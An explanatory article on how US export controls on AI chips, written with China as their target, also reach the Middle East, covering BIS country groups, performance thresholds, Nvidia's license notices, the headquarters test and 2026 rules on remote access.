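# Do US AI chip controls aimed at China also cover the Middle East? Reading the reach and the target of an export rule

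## How do US chip rules say whom they cover?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces US restrictions on exporting the chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for AI chips bound for China. A year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including much of the Middle East, by citing lists of countries it had drawn up for other purposes.

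The reach of an export rule is the set of transactions that it subjects to a license, or that it delays or stops in practice. Its target is the actor whose access to chips the government wants to limit, and that actor may be based far from the places the rule reaches. In late 2023, for example, an exporter would have needed a license to ship H100s, then Nvidia's leading data center chip, to Saudi Arabia, whether the buyer was a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, or of OVHcloud, a French cloud provider. Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, expected BIS to refuse a license for the Alibaba subsidiary and grant one for the OVHcloud subsidiary. Both sales fell within the rule's reach, but only the sale to the Alibaba subsidiary looks like one that the government wanted to prevent.

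With the text of a rule and the current country lists, a patient reader can work out which sales need a license. The target takes more inference, because officials do not always name it. In 2022 BIS wrote at length about China's armed forces. Four years later it announced a rule on the use of chips over a network, and the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers only to data centers in "third countries" and never mentions China. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.)

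### The parts of a license requirement

A license requirement for chips combines an item, a destination, an end user and an end use, and BIS attaches a review policy for deciding applications. The agency can change any one of these without changing the others.

Whether the rules cover an export depends first on the item. BIS puts controlled goods on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a code. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers, so AI chips have the code 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them have the code 4A090. These two entries and a few related ones make up the "advanced computing items". Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also apply to many chips that foreign manufacturers make with US equipment.

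For most goods, the exporter then looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control. If the relevant boxes are empty, the exporter needs no license. The exporter must still check for restrictions on end uses and end users, according to *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, a guide from the training firm Learn Export Compliance. AI chips are handled differently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738*, the part of the EAR that introduces the list and the chart, some entries set license requirements without using the chart. The main requirement in 3A090 is set this way. The entry itself specifies the destinations, and since 2023 it has done so by Country Group, a list of countries that rules can cite by a letter and a number.

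An end-user control depends on who buys or receives the chips, and an end-use control depends on how the chips will be used. Both can apply in a country where the chips would otherwise need no license, and both usually depend on what the exporter knows. CSET notes that "knowledge" here includes awareness that a future violation is likely. When BIS reviews a license application, a presumption of approval means that the applicant can expect a license unless BIS finds a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial means the reverse, and case-by-case review starts with no presumption.

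CSET worked through the October 2023 rule with real chips and companies. Its examples show how much depends on each part.

| Chip | Buyer | Likely outcome under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data center) | Any buyer in China | License needed, probably denied |
| Nvidia H100 | Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | License needed, probably denied |
| Nvidia H100 | OVHcloud subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | License needed, probably approved |
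| Nvidia H100 | Tencent subsidiary in Germany | License needed, decided case by case |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | Any buyer in China | Application to BIS at least 25 days before shipment |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam | No license needed |

If the OVHcloud subsidiary were in Germany, the H100 would need no license, because neither the country nor the company would be on a relevant list. An H100 for Tencent's subsidiary in Germany does need one, because a headquarters test covers companies anywhere if they or their ultimate parents are based in China or another listed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) classifies this test as an end-user control. A Chinese-owned buyer in Vietnam could receive a gaming card without a license, although its application for an H100 would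 probably fail.

Three changes in 2026 each altered a different part of the rules. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau, those in the class of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one. One of the policy's conditions is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

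The July change concerned a destination, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took the UAE off two lists of countries of concern, D:3 and D:4, and put it on A:5, a list of favored partners. Such a move changes a country's position under every rule that cites those lists, whatever the goods.

In November BIS added a restriction based on end use. Exporters now need a license to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also reports that the same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand by name as destinations, with BIS citing the risk of diversion.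 Diversion means that a controlled item goes to a user or country for which BIS has not authorized it. A rule can therefore specify destinations by name, by group, or both.

### Which chips need a license

BIS defines the controlled chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

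MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation computes D = A × B + C, the basic step in multiplying matrices, which is most of what an AI chip does. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counted the industry's way, has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4800, as does a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

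Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and for these the highest TPP counts. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. CSET points out that the sum includes everything on one circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by mounting several weaker chips together.

The second measure is performance density: TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. Under the October 2023 rule, a data center chip falls under the strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, if it has either

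- a TPP of 4800 or more, or
- a performance density of at least 5.92, combined with a TPP of at least 1600.

BIS said it added the second line, which tests density, because a buyer who could not get one chip above 4800 might otherwise buy several smaller ones and connect them. Lowering the TPP threshold to 1600 instead would have caught older data center chips and gaming chips that, in CSET's reading, the government did not want to control. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1600 meets the density test if its logic dies cover about 270 square millimeters or less. For a chip just short of 4800, the limit is about 811 square millimeters. To stay out of 3A090.a, a designer must therefore make the chip slower or spread the same performance over more silicon.

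Less powerful data center chips fall under a second paragraph, 3A090.b. It applies at a TPP from 2400 to just under 4800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or at a TPP of 1600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92. Exporters could send these chips to many destinations under a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without an individual license. The same exception covered chips with a TPP of 4800 or more that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. Such chips with a TPP below 4800 were outside 3A090. This is why the rules for the gaming card in the table differ so much from those for the H100.

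The rules also use TPP to measure whole data centers. The November 2026 end-use control applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, the equivalent of 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each.

### What the Country Groups are for

The table of Country Groups is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which dates from 1996, long before the chip controls. The table mainly determines where exporters may rely on license exceptions, but chip rules also use it to define which destinations require a license.

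Each D group lists countries of concern for a different reason. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela into several of these groups, it described D:1 as covering national security and D:4 as covering missile technology. The chip requirement does not use D:2, for nuclear weapons, or D:3, for chemical and biological weapons. D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

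BIS copies its list of D:5 countries from the State Department, whose version prevails where the two differ. For example, the State Department ended Cambodia's listing as an arms-embargoed country in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) then removed the country from D:5, effective February 2026. A decision about weapons sales therefore took Cambodia out of the group that faces the strictest chip policy, without a separate judgment about chips.

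A:5 and A:6 list favored partners. They are newer than the rest of the table, missing from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2012) but present in the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2014). They ordinarily mark the countries that can receive sensitive goods under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, on broader terms for A:5 than for A:6.

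Because each group answers a separate question, a country can be in a D group and an A group at the same time. Israel is in D:4 because of missile technology and in A:6 as a partner. The October 2023 requirement settles such cases with a subtraction:

covered destinations = (D:1 or D:4 or D:5) minus (A:5 or A:6)

The rule therefore excluded Israel. It covered the UAE, which was also in D:4 at the time but in neither A group. It also excluded Cyprus, which was then in both D:5 and A:6. Today's table lists Cyprus in no D group.

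A country's place in D:4 reflects a concern about missiles, not a finding about AI chips. BIS may have had good reasons to reuse the list for chips, but the list itself doesn't provide them.

### The October 2022 rule and "regional stability"

The first of the chip controls applied almost only to the country it targeted, China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send the items they cover to China or transfer them within it, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The agency said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. It also invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for the chips.

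This rule's main control applied only to China, and its formal ground was "regional stability". The new entries also carried an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so even this rule covered part of the Middle East.

"Regional stability" is one of a fixed set of reasons for control in the EAR, along with others such as national security and anti-terrorism. In practice, it directs the exporter to the section of the regulations that contains the license requirement and the review policy. A newcomer may misread it as a reference to some unstable region, perhaps the Middle East. In 2022 BIS applied the label to chips bound for China. In 2023 it kept the label and applied it to a set of destinations that included Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Belarus and Venezuela. Those four countries don't belong to a single region, so the label isn't evidence of which region, if any, BIS had in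 mind.

BIS first extended the rules in January 2023, when it added Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs administration, because of the risk that chips shipped there would be diverted to the mainland. It did not need to add Hong Kong, which US export rules already treat as part of China. The change extended the rules' reach to one more territory but left their target the same. Macau is not in Country Group D:5 because it is not on the State Department's embargo list, so later chip rules use the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5" to cover China and the other embargoed countries.

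## When did controls written for China first reach the Middle East?

Apart from Iran and Syria, the US chip controls first reached the Middle East in mid-2023, when the government privately told Nvidia that some sales there needed a license. Nvidia disclosed the notice in late August. The public had no official explanation for the restriction until seven weeks later, in October, when BIS published a rule that required all exporters to get licenses for much of the region and cited the risk of diversion.

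### The notice to Nvidia

Nvidia disclosed the notice on August 28, 2023, in a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*, Nvidia wrote that the government had informed it of "an additional licensing requirement" for some A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". The A100 is the data center chip that preceded the H100. Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason.

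According to the filing, the notice came in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter, which ran from May 1 to July 30, so the public learned of it between four and seventeen weeks later.

Nvidia's wording only roughly matches the headlines, which described a restriction on the Middle East. The requirement applied to a subset of the products, and the phrase "certain customers" suggests that for some sales it depended on the buyer as well as the country. Nvidia gave the Middle East as one example of the "other regions" and did not list the rest.

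The previous quarterly report helps date the change. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2023), which covers the three months to April 30, names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia in its account of existing chip restrictions. Nvidia warned that the government could change the rules at any time and listed products that might be restricted next: the A800 and H800, which it was selling in China as substitutes for the restricted chips, and the RTX 4090 gaming card. The new requirement instead extended licensing to new destinations for chips that already needed a license for China.

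### Is-informed letters

BIS usually changes license requirements by publishing a rule. It can also tell a single company by letter that certain exports now need a license. Trade lawyers call this an is-informed letter because the regulations allow BIS to impose the requirement by informing the exporter. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted that BIS rarely used such letters.

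On August 26, 2022, the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license for any future export of the A100 or H100 to China or Russia, effective immediately. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes Nvidia's filing about the letter. According to Nvidia, as reported by finanzen.at (2022), the government's reason was that the chips might go to a "military end use" or "military end user" in China and Russia. BIS published the October 2022 rule six weeks after the letter. In 2023, a private notice again came before a public rule in October, but Nvidia disclosed much less about that notice.

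| | August 2022 notice | Mid-2023 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Products | A100 and H100, and systems containing them | A "subset" of A100 and H100 products |
| Destinations disclosed | China (including Hong Kong) and Russia | "Some countries in the Middle East" and other regions |
| Reason disclosed | Risk of military use in China and Russia | None |
| Time from notice to disclosure | Five days at most | At least four weeks |

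The 2023 notice to Nvidia was almost certainly an is-informed letter, although Nvidia did not call it one. In the filing, Nvidia said the government "informed" it of the requirement. Nellis and Cherney (2023) reported for Reuters that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, had also received "an informed letter with similar restrictions". Their source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, said the letter had no material impact on AMD's revenue.

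The legal basis of the 2023 letters would help show their target, but Nvidia did not disclose which provision BIS had used. Lowenstein Sandler placed the 2022 letter under Section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, the military in one of six countries. In 2022 these were Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, none of which is in the Middle East. If BIS relied on the same section in 2023, its legal ground must have been diversion from the Middle East to one of the listed countries, because the section did not cover concerns about Middle Eastern militaries such as the Saudi armed forces. But the EAR contain other is-informed provisions, so BIS may have relied on a different one.

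The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Fox Business that it could neither confirm nor deny "any company-specific actions" because a federal statute, 50 USC 4820(h), restricts what it can release about specific licenses. BIS described the same limit in the preamble to the October 2023 rule, after a commenter asked for fuller licensing statistics. The statute protects confidential business information, which BIS may release only after a determination that doing so is in the national interest.

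Outsiders therefore depend on the companies to learn about these letters. Nvidia disclosed its notice in a report to investors, while the AMD letter became known through a leak. A company might never mention a letter it considered too minor to interest its investors, so there may be other cases.

### How the press supplied a reason

Nellis and Cherney wrote that it was not immediately clear what risks exports to the Middle East posed. They then reported the reason Nvidia had relayed in 2022, with the correct date. Because the two statements are close together, readers will probably assume that China's military is also the reason for the new restriction. Their quotation also ends at "in China", although the 2022 notice referred to China and Russia. The full wording might have led readers to wonder whether the government was worried about chips reaching Russia through the Middle East.

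Many outlets printed the same report. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* (2023) is an early version, written before the Commerce Department had replied, and The Jakarta Post (2023) carried a later one that includes the AMD letter. The report's evidence for the new requirement was Nvidia's filing, a short company statement and one unnamed source.

Other journalists attributed the requirement to concerns about diversion. In *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, Lin reported that The Guardian had described it as a way to stop resale to China. Lin added that the A100 and H100 were still on sale in Chinese black markets, which suggested that buyers in other countries were reselling them. This explanation was still a guess in August, and Lin cited no official for it, but BIS gave a similar reason for its rule in October.

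The German broadcaster DW more cautiously described leakage through the Middle East as a possibility, reasoning that the countries there that were investing heavily in AI had also grown closer to China. The most direct evidence of smuggling in its article involved places outside the region. Chinese vendors had told Reuters in June 2023 that they often got their chips from companies registered in countries such as India, Taiwan and Singapore, and the October rule left all three outside its country scope.

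On August 31 a Commerce Department spokesperson said that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". Two later reports got the situation wrong in opposite ways. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that the chips were on a "no-export" list for some countries, although the filing it quoted refers to a licensing requirement. Silicon UK's *US Denies Restricting AI Chip Sales To Middle East* presented the statement as a denial that the restrictions had expanded.

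The spokesperson denied only that the government was blocking sales. The department declined to comment on whether there was a new license requirement. Nellis pointed out in *U.S. denies blocking chip sales to Middle East* that neither company had disclosed whether it had applied for licenses or what the answer was. The denial would therefore be true whether BIS had granted every application or had not yet decided any.

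### The October 2023 rule, clause by clause

BIS announced the rule on October 17, 2023, with an effective date of November 17. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply the controls at once to data center products with a TPP of 4800 or more. The notice covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

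The preamble to the rule suggests a possible motive for the October 23 notice. BIS wrote there that a six-month delay in the 2022 controls would have let buyers in China acquire equipment and stockpile parts. It did not make that argument about the notice, but the same logic would apply to any buyer who expected to need a license in a few weeks.

The controls reached the Middle East through Section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, to which the entry for AI chips, 3A090, refers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the words "China and Macau" in the entry's license requirement with the three D groups, minus the members of A:5 and A:6. China and Macau remained covered, since China is in D:5 and Macau is in the wider set of D groups. But the main destination clause no longer named any country, so the absence of Saudi Arabia or the UAE from the wording is no evidence that BIS overlooked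 them or wanted to hide them.

Readers had to work out for themselves which countries the groups contained. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told its investors that the new requirements covered Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, among others, but not Israel. The law firm Kelley Drye used the UAE as its example in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023). Israel was exempt because the rule excluded members of groups A:5 and A:6. That exclusion applies by country, without any judgment about the particular buyer.

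The buyer matters at the next stage, when BIS reviews the application. Under Section 742.6(b)(10)(ii), applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau generally get a presumption of approval, while those for D:5 and Macau get a presumption of denial. A company does not get the presumption of approval if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. CSET therefore expected BIS to refuse Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary and approve OVHcloud's.

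A presumption of approval does not guarantee a license or set a deadline for a decision. BIS wrote that it would "generally" apply the policy, which leaves room for exceptions. In its October filing, Nvidia warned that it had no assurance that the government would grant licenses or act on requests in time. The stated policy also does not establish how BIS handled Gulf applications in the following years.

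The headquarters test also treats Chinese and Gulf companies differently. It applies to Chinese companies even in places such as Germany, but it did not apply to companies based in the UAE, which was not in D:5. An Emirati company needed a BIS license for a data center at home but not for the same one in Germany.

In a preamble passage on 4A004, an entry for certain specialized computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a headquarters test that would also cover companies from D:1 and D:4 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS limits the test to Macau and D:5 countries, and Nvidia read it the same way. The wider wording looks like a drafting error.

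Chips that qualified for the rule's new license exception also faced lighter treatment in the Gulf than in China. BIS required advance notice for exports to China and Macau, but not to other destinations in D:1 or D:4 that were outside D:5. For those other destinations, the exporter needed only a written purchase order. An exporter with such an order could send a gaming card such as the RTX 4090 to a shop in Dubai without notifying BIS first.

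Exporters could not use this same exception for any military end use or military end user in the D groups. BIS noted that this restriction applied to more countries than its existing rules on military buyers did. An exporter who wanted to sell the gaming card to the Saudi armed forces would therefore have needed a license. The risk of diversion to China does not obviously explain this requirement. BIS may have wanted to review every military sale to any country of concern.

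Country scope varied within the October package. BIS applied the chip controls to the wide set of D groups, but it extended its end-use controls on supercomputers and the production of advanced chips only to Macau and D:5. Kelley Drye reports that a companion rule, published the same day, extended controls on chipmaking equipment from China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. So the package required new licenses to send AI chips to the UAE, but it did not extend the equipment rule there.

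The difference makes sense if BIS was mainly worried about goods moving on to China, because a buyer can resell a chip far more easily than a chip factory. It makes less sense if BIS wanted to stop Gulf states from building their own chip industries. The evidence is weaker for supercomputers, since anyone building one in the Gulf would have needed licenses for the chips anyway.

### One requirement, two reasons

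The reason a country is in group D:1 or D:4 is different from the reason BIS decided in October 2023 to require a license for AI chips based on membership in those groups.

| Country Group | Why a country is in the group | Why BIS required chip licenses for the group |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security concern | Potential diversion to Macau or D:5 |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Potential diversion to Macau or D:5 |
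| D:5 | US arms embargo | Activities of concern in these countries, above all China's military modernization |

In the preamble paragraph that introduces the wider requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the expansion "warranted because of the potential diversion concern" about activities in or with Macau or a D:5 destination. On this wording, countries such as Saudi Arabia come into it as places from which chips might travel onward to those destinations. D:5 includes Russia and Iran as well as China, so the sentence on its own does not single out China. The rule's summary does, giving the purpose of the revisions as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military.

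Kelley Drye describes the rule as adding requirements for countries that "present a heightened risk for diversion to China". This presents BIS's reason for the requirement as a finding about each country. But BIS had not drawn up D:1 or D:4 by asking where chips were likely to be diverted, and the places that Chinese vendors had named to Reuters were outside the requirement.

The missile concern and the risk of diversion can also change independently. If a country resolves US concerns about missiles and leaves D:4, and no other D group covers it, its chip requirement under this clause ends even if the risk of diversion has not changed. A country that stops every illegal shipment still stays within the clause as long as the missile concern remains. BIS can correct such mismatches by moving countries between groups or adding them by name, and it did both in 2026.

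The diversion reason is good evidence of who the target was, since BIS gave it in the rule itself, and the review policy and the headquarters test both fit it. It doesn't settle the question, because BIS may have had other reasons that it didn't state publicly. The preamble doesn't show whether officials also wanted, for instance, a way to bargain with Gulf governments over their ties to China. The October explanation also may not apply to the letters of mid-2023, for which BIS never publicly gave a reason.

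### What Nvidia said about its sales

Nvidia told Reuters that the new requirement for the Middle East "doesn't affect a meaningful portion of our revenue". Much of the August coverage repeated that the restrictions would not have an "immediate material impact" on Nvidia's results. That phrase comes from a separate statement about future controls. Fox Business printed the full sentence, in which Nvidia said it did not expect such an impact from "additional export restrictions, if adopted". The Middle East requirement was already in force.

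Investors seem to have agreed, as Nvidia's shares rose from about $464 at the open on the day of the filing to $492 at the close two days later. In 2022, by contrast, the shares fell another 6.6% in after-hours trading once the company disclosed the letter about China and Russia.

Outsiders could not check the claim against Nvidia's accounts, because the company did not report revenue from the Middle East. Nellis and Cherney noted that all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan together made up 13.9% of the quarter's $13.5 billion in sales, or about $1.9 billion. Sales to Middle Eastern customers could have exceeded that amount, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where it sends the bill, even if the final customer is somewhere else, according to its spring report. Chips that a server maker in Taiwan bought for a data center in Abu Dhabi could count as Taiwanese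 sales.

The October rule covered both China and the Middle East and involved larger sums. At first Nvidia expected no meaningful effect in the near term because of worldwide demand for its products. It also warned that it might have to move some operations out of the affected countries.

Five weeks later, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) of November 21 reported that sales to "China and other affected destinations" of products that now needed licenses had made up about 20 to 25% of data center revenue over the past few quarters. Data center revenue was $14.5 billion in the quarter that had just ended, so that share would be roughly $2.9 to $3.6 billion. Nvidia expected these sales to "decline significantly" in the next quarter, but it expected growth in other regions to more than make up for the decline.

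The figure combines China with every other affected country, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia had been selling in the Gulf. When an analyst asked chief financial officer Colette Kress about China alone, she gave the same combined number. The figure is also a share of past sales, not a forecast of losses. A summary at the top of MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* mistakenly says that the rules would cut 20 to 25% of data center revenue. Kress had predicted a large fall in sales to the affected countries but did not say those sales would disappear.

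Kress also said that Nvidia was working with some customers in China and the Middle East to apply for licenses, and that it was too early to know whether the government would grant them "for any significant amount of revenue". She grouped these customers together, although the rule gave most Middle Eastern buyers a presumption of approval and Chinese buyers a presumption of denial. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* (King, 2023), she said the company's sales forecast would have been higher without the new rules.

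All of these statements are about Nvidia's revenue, which is a poor measure of how the controls affected buyers in the Gulf. Nvidia had more demand than it needed to keep growing, so if a customer in Riyadh had to wait months for a license, the company could sell the same chips to someone in Texas without losing revenue.

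## How else can a rule affect a country it does not name?

Even if BIS takes a country off every list of concern, some chip sales there still need a US license. The UAE joined the favored partners in group A:5 in July 2026, but an exporter who sells H100s in Dubai must still ask who owns the buyer and how the buyer will use them. US rules also cover many foreign-made chips, and still apply after the first buyer resells them. Since November 2026, renting chips to a new customer can also require a license, even if the chips don't move.

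### The headquarters test

Under the headquarters test, an exporter needs a license to send AI chips to a Dubai subsidiary of Alibaba, whatever Country Group the UAE is in.

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created it in 2023 as an end-user control. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, made the test for those chips part of a requirement that covered every destination. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the plan's new requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that companies then wondered whether BIS had also suspended the older test. BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that it had not. In June, its *Frequently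 Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test also covers servers and other products that contain the chips.

Exporters still have to interpret the test's main terms for themselves. *NOT Letting The Chips Fall Where They May* (2023), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the original rule defined neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company". *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), by another law firm, Baker McKenzie, adds that exporters have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. The 2026 guidance did not settle this, and it used the plural "ultimate parent companies" at one point.

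Suppose a Saudi fund and a Chinese cloud company each own half of a joint venture in Riyadh. If a company can have several ultimate parents, the Chinese owner is enough to bring the venture under the test. If it can have only one, the exporter has to decide which owner counts, or whether either does. An exporter to Riyadh needs a license either way, so the answer mainly affects the venture's chances of getting one. For a similar venture in Abu Dhabi, whether the exporter needs a license could depend on the answer.

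A Chinese company may now have a better chance of getting some chips at home than in the Gulf. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its review policy for H200-class chips bound for China and Macau, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located elsewhere. One possible reason is that only shipments to China and Macau count toward the new policy's cap on sales volumes.

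BIS has also written a rule based on ownership. Exporters generally need a license to supply organizations on the Entity List. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that in September 2025 BIS extended the list's license requirements to foreign companies that listed organizations own by 50% or more, alone or together. If one listed company owned 30% of a Dubai firm and another owned 20%, the rule would cover the Dubai firm. BIS later suspended the rule, and the suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026 unless BIS extended it.

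### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan, and an order for a customer in Riyadh may never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under US law. In outline, it covers a foreign-made chip if

- the chip's performance puts it in a controlled class, such as 3A090, and
- the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.

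A chip that meets these conditions is "subject to the EAR", and the other controls then determine whether its sale needs a license. A server maker in Taiwan that ships H100s to Riyadh therefore needs the same license as one in California. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended this rule to chips bound for any country. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope.

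BIS applied the same reasoning to Chinese chips in May 2025, when it warned companies about the risks of using advanced ones, including Huawei's Ascend line. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) sets out the argument. The manufacturers probably used controlled US software, technology or equipment, which would make the chips subject to the EAR. Someone would then probably have needed a license during design or production. If nobody obtained one, a violation has already occurred, and General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows of it from using, servicing or reselling the chips. Covington compares this to BIS's treatment of aircraft bound for Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023.

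A Saudi data center that bought Ascend chips could therefore break US law without dealing with any American company. The warning presumably targets Huawei, but it also makes the main alternative to US chips riskier for buyers in the Gulf. Whether the rules cover a given chip depends on facts that a buyer can't easily check, such as which equipment a Chinese factory used, and BIS wrote only that the chips were "likely" subject to its rules.

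### After the first sale

Under US export law, a reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, while an in-country transfer changes the item's end user or end use within one foreign country. Either can require a license. If a company in Abu Dhabi sells its used H100s to a buyer in Egypt, that is a reexport to a country in group D:4. If it sells them to a Chinese-owned company in Abu Dhabi, that is an in-country transfer to a buyer covered by the headquarters test. The seller needs a US license in both cases, even if it is an Emirati company and bought the chips years earlier.

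The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) says that the controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity". It warns that a foreign data center operator may be liable for restricted chips that its tenants or their subtenants bring into the building. An operator in Dubai that provides only space, power and cooling might not expect export rules to affect it. The firm describes this liability as a legal risk and does not report that any such operator has been penalized.

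BIS's May 2026 guidance does not, "until further notice", require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using or servicing chips they already hold. Baker McKenzie reads this as relief from General Prohibition 10 for operators who obtained chips in breach of the headquarters test. But BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and it can withdraw the relief at any time.

### What the exporter knows

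Where a control depends on the exporter's "knowledge", being aware that a violation is likely counts as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. ArentFox Schiff reports that BIS does not consider a certificate from the customer enough. The seller must also consider everything it learns in the normal course of business. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should prompt a seller to investigate further.

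Under a knowledge-based control, two exporters selling identical servers to the same operator in Abu Dhabi may face different license requirements. Suppose one has seen a presentation in which the operator promises most of its capacity to an AI developer in Beijing. That exporter may need a license that the other, who doesn't know of the promise and has no reason to suspect it, does not. An outsider with only the regulations and the shipping records could not tell the two sales apart, so the control's reach is hard to measure even after the fact.

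### Control of remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could usually rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from giving customers remote access to chips those customers could not have imported.

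Under the existing rules, it was generally legal to rent out chips that stayed in Malaysia. According to Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal under those rules.

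Some in Congress thought BIS needed new powers to control such rentals. The House of Representatives passed a bill to grant them, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) examined in March. BIS instead used its existing powers to restrict the chips themselves, according to the service a data center will provide with them, and did not declare cloud computing an export.

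The new end-use control, Section 744.24 of the EAR, restricts chips for data centers that provide significant computing power to the kinds of companies the headquarters test covers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". The headquarters test already covered Chinese companies that acquired chips abroad, and the new control covers those that rent them. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

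The threshold for "significant" computing power is anything above 12 million TPP. The law firms describe this as a measure of what the data center provides to the covered customers, so an operator's other chips should not count. It is less clear whether BIS will add up the capacity provided to unrelated Chinese customers, because its explanation refers to "an entity" in one sentence and "companies" elsewhere.

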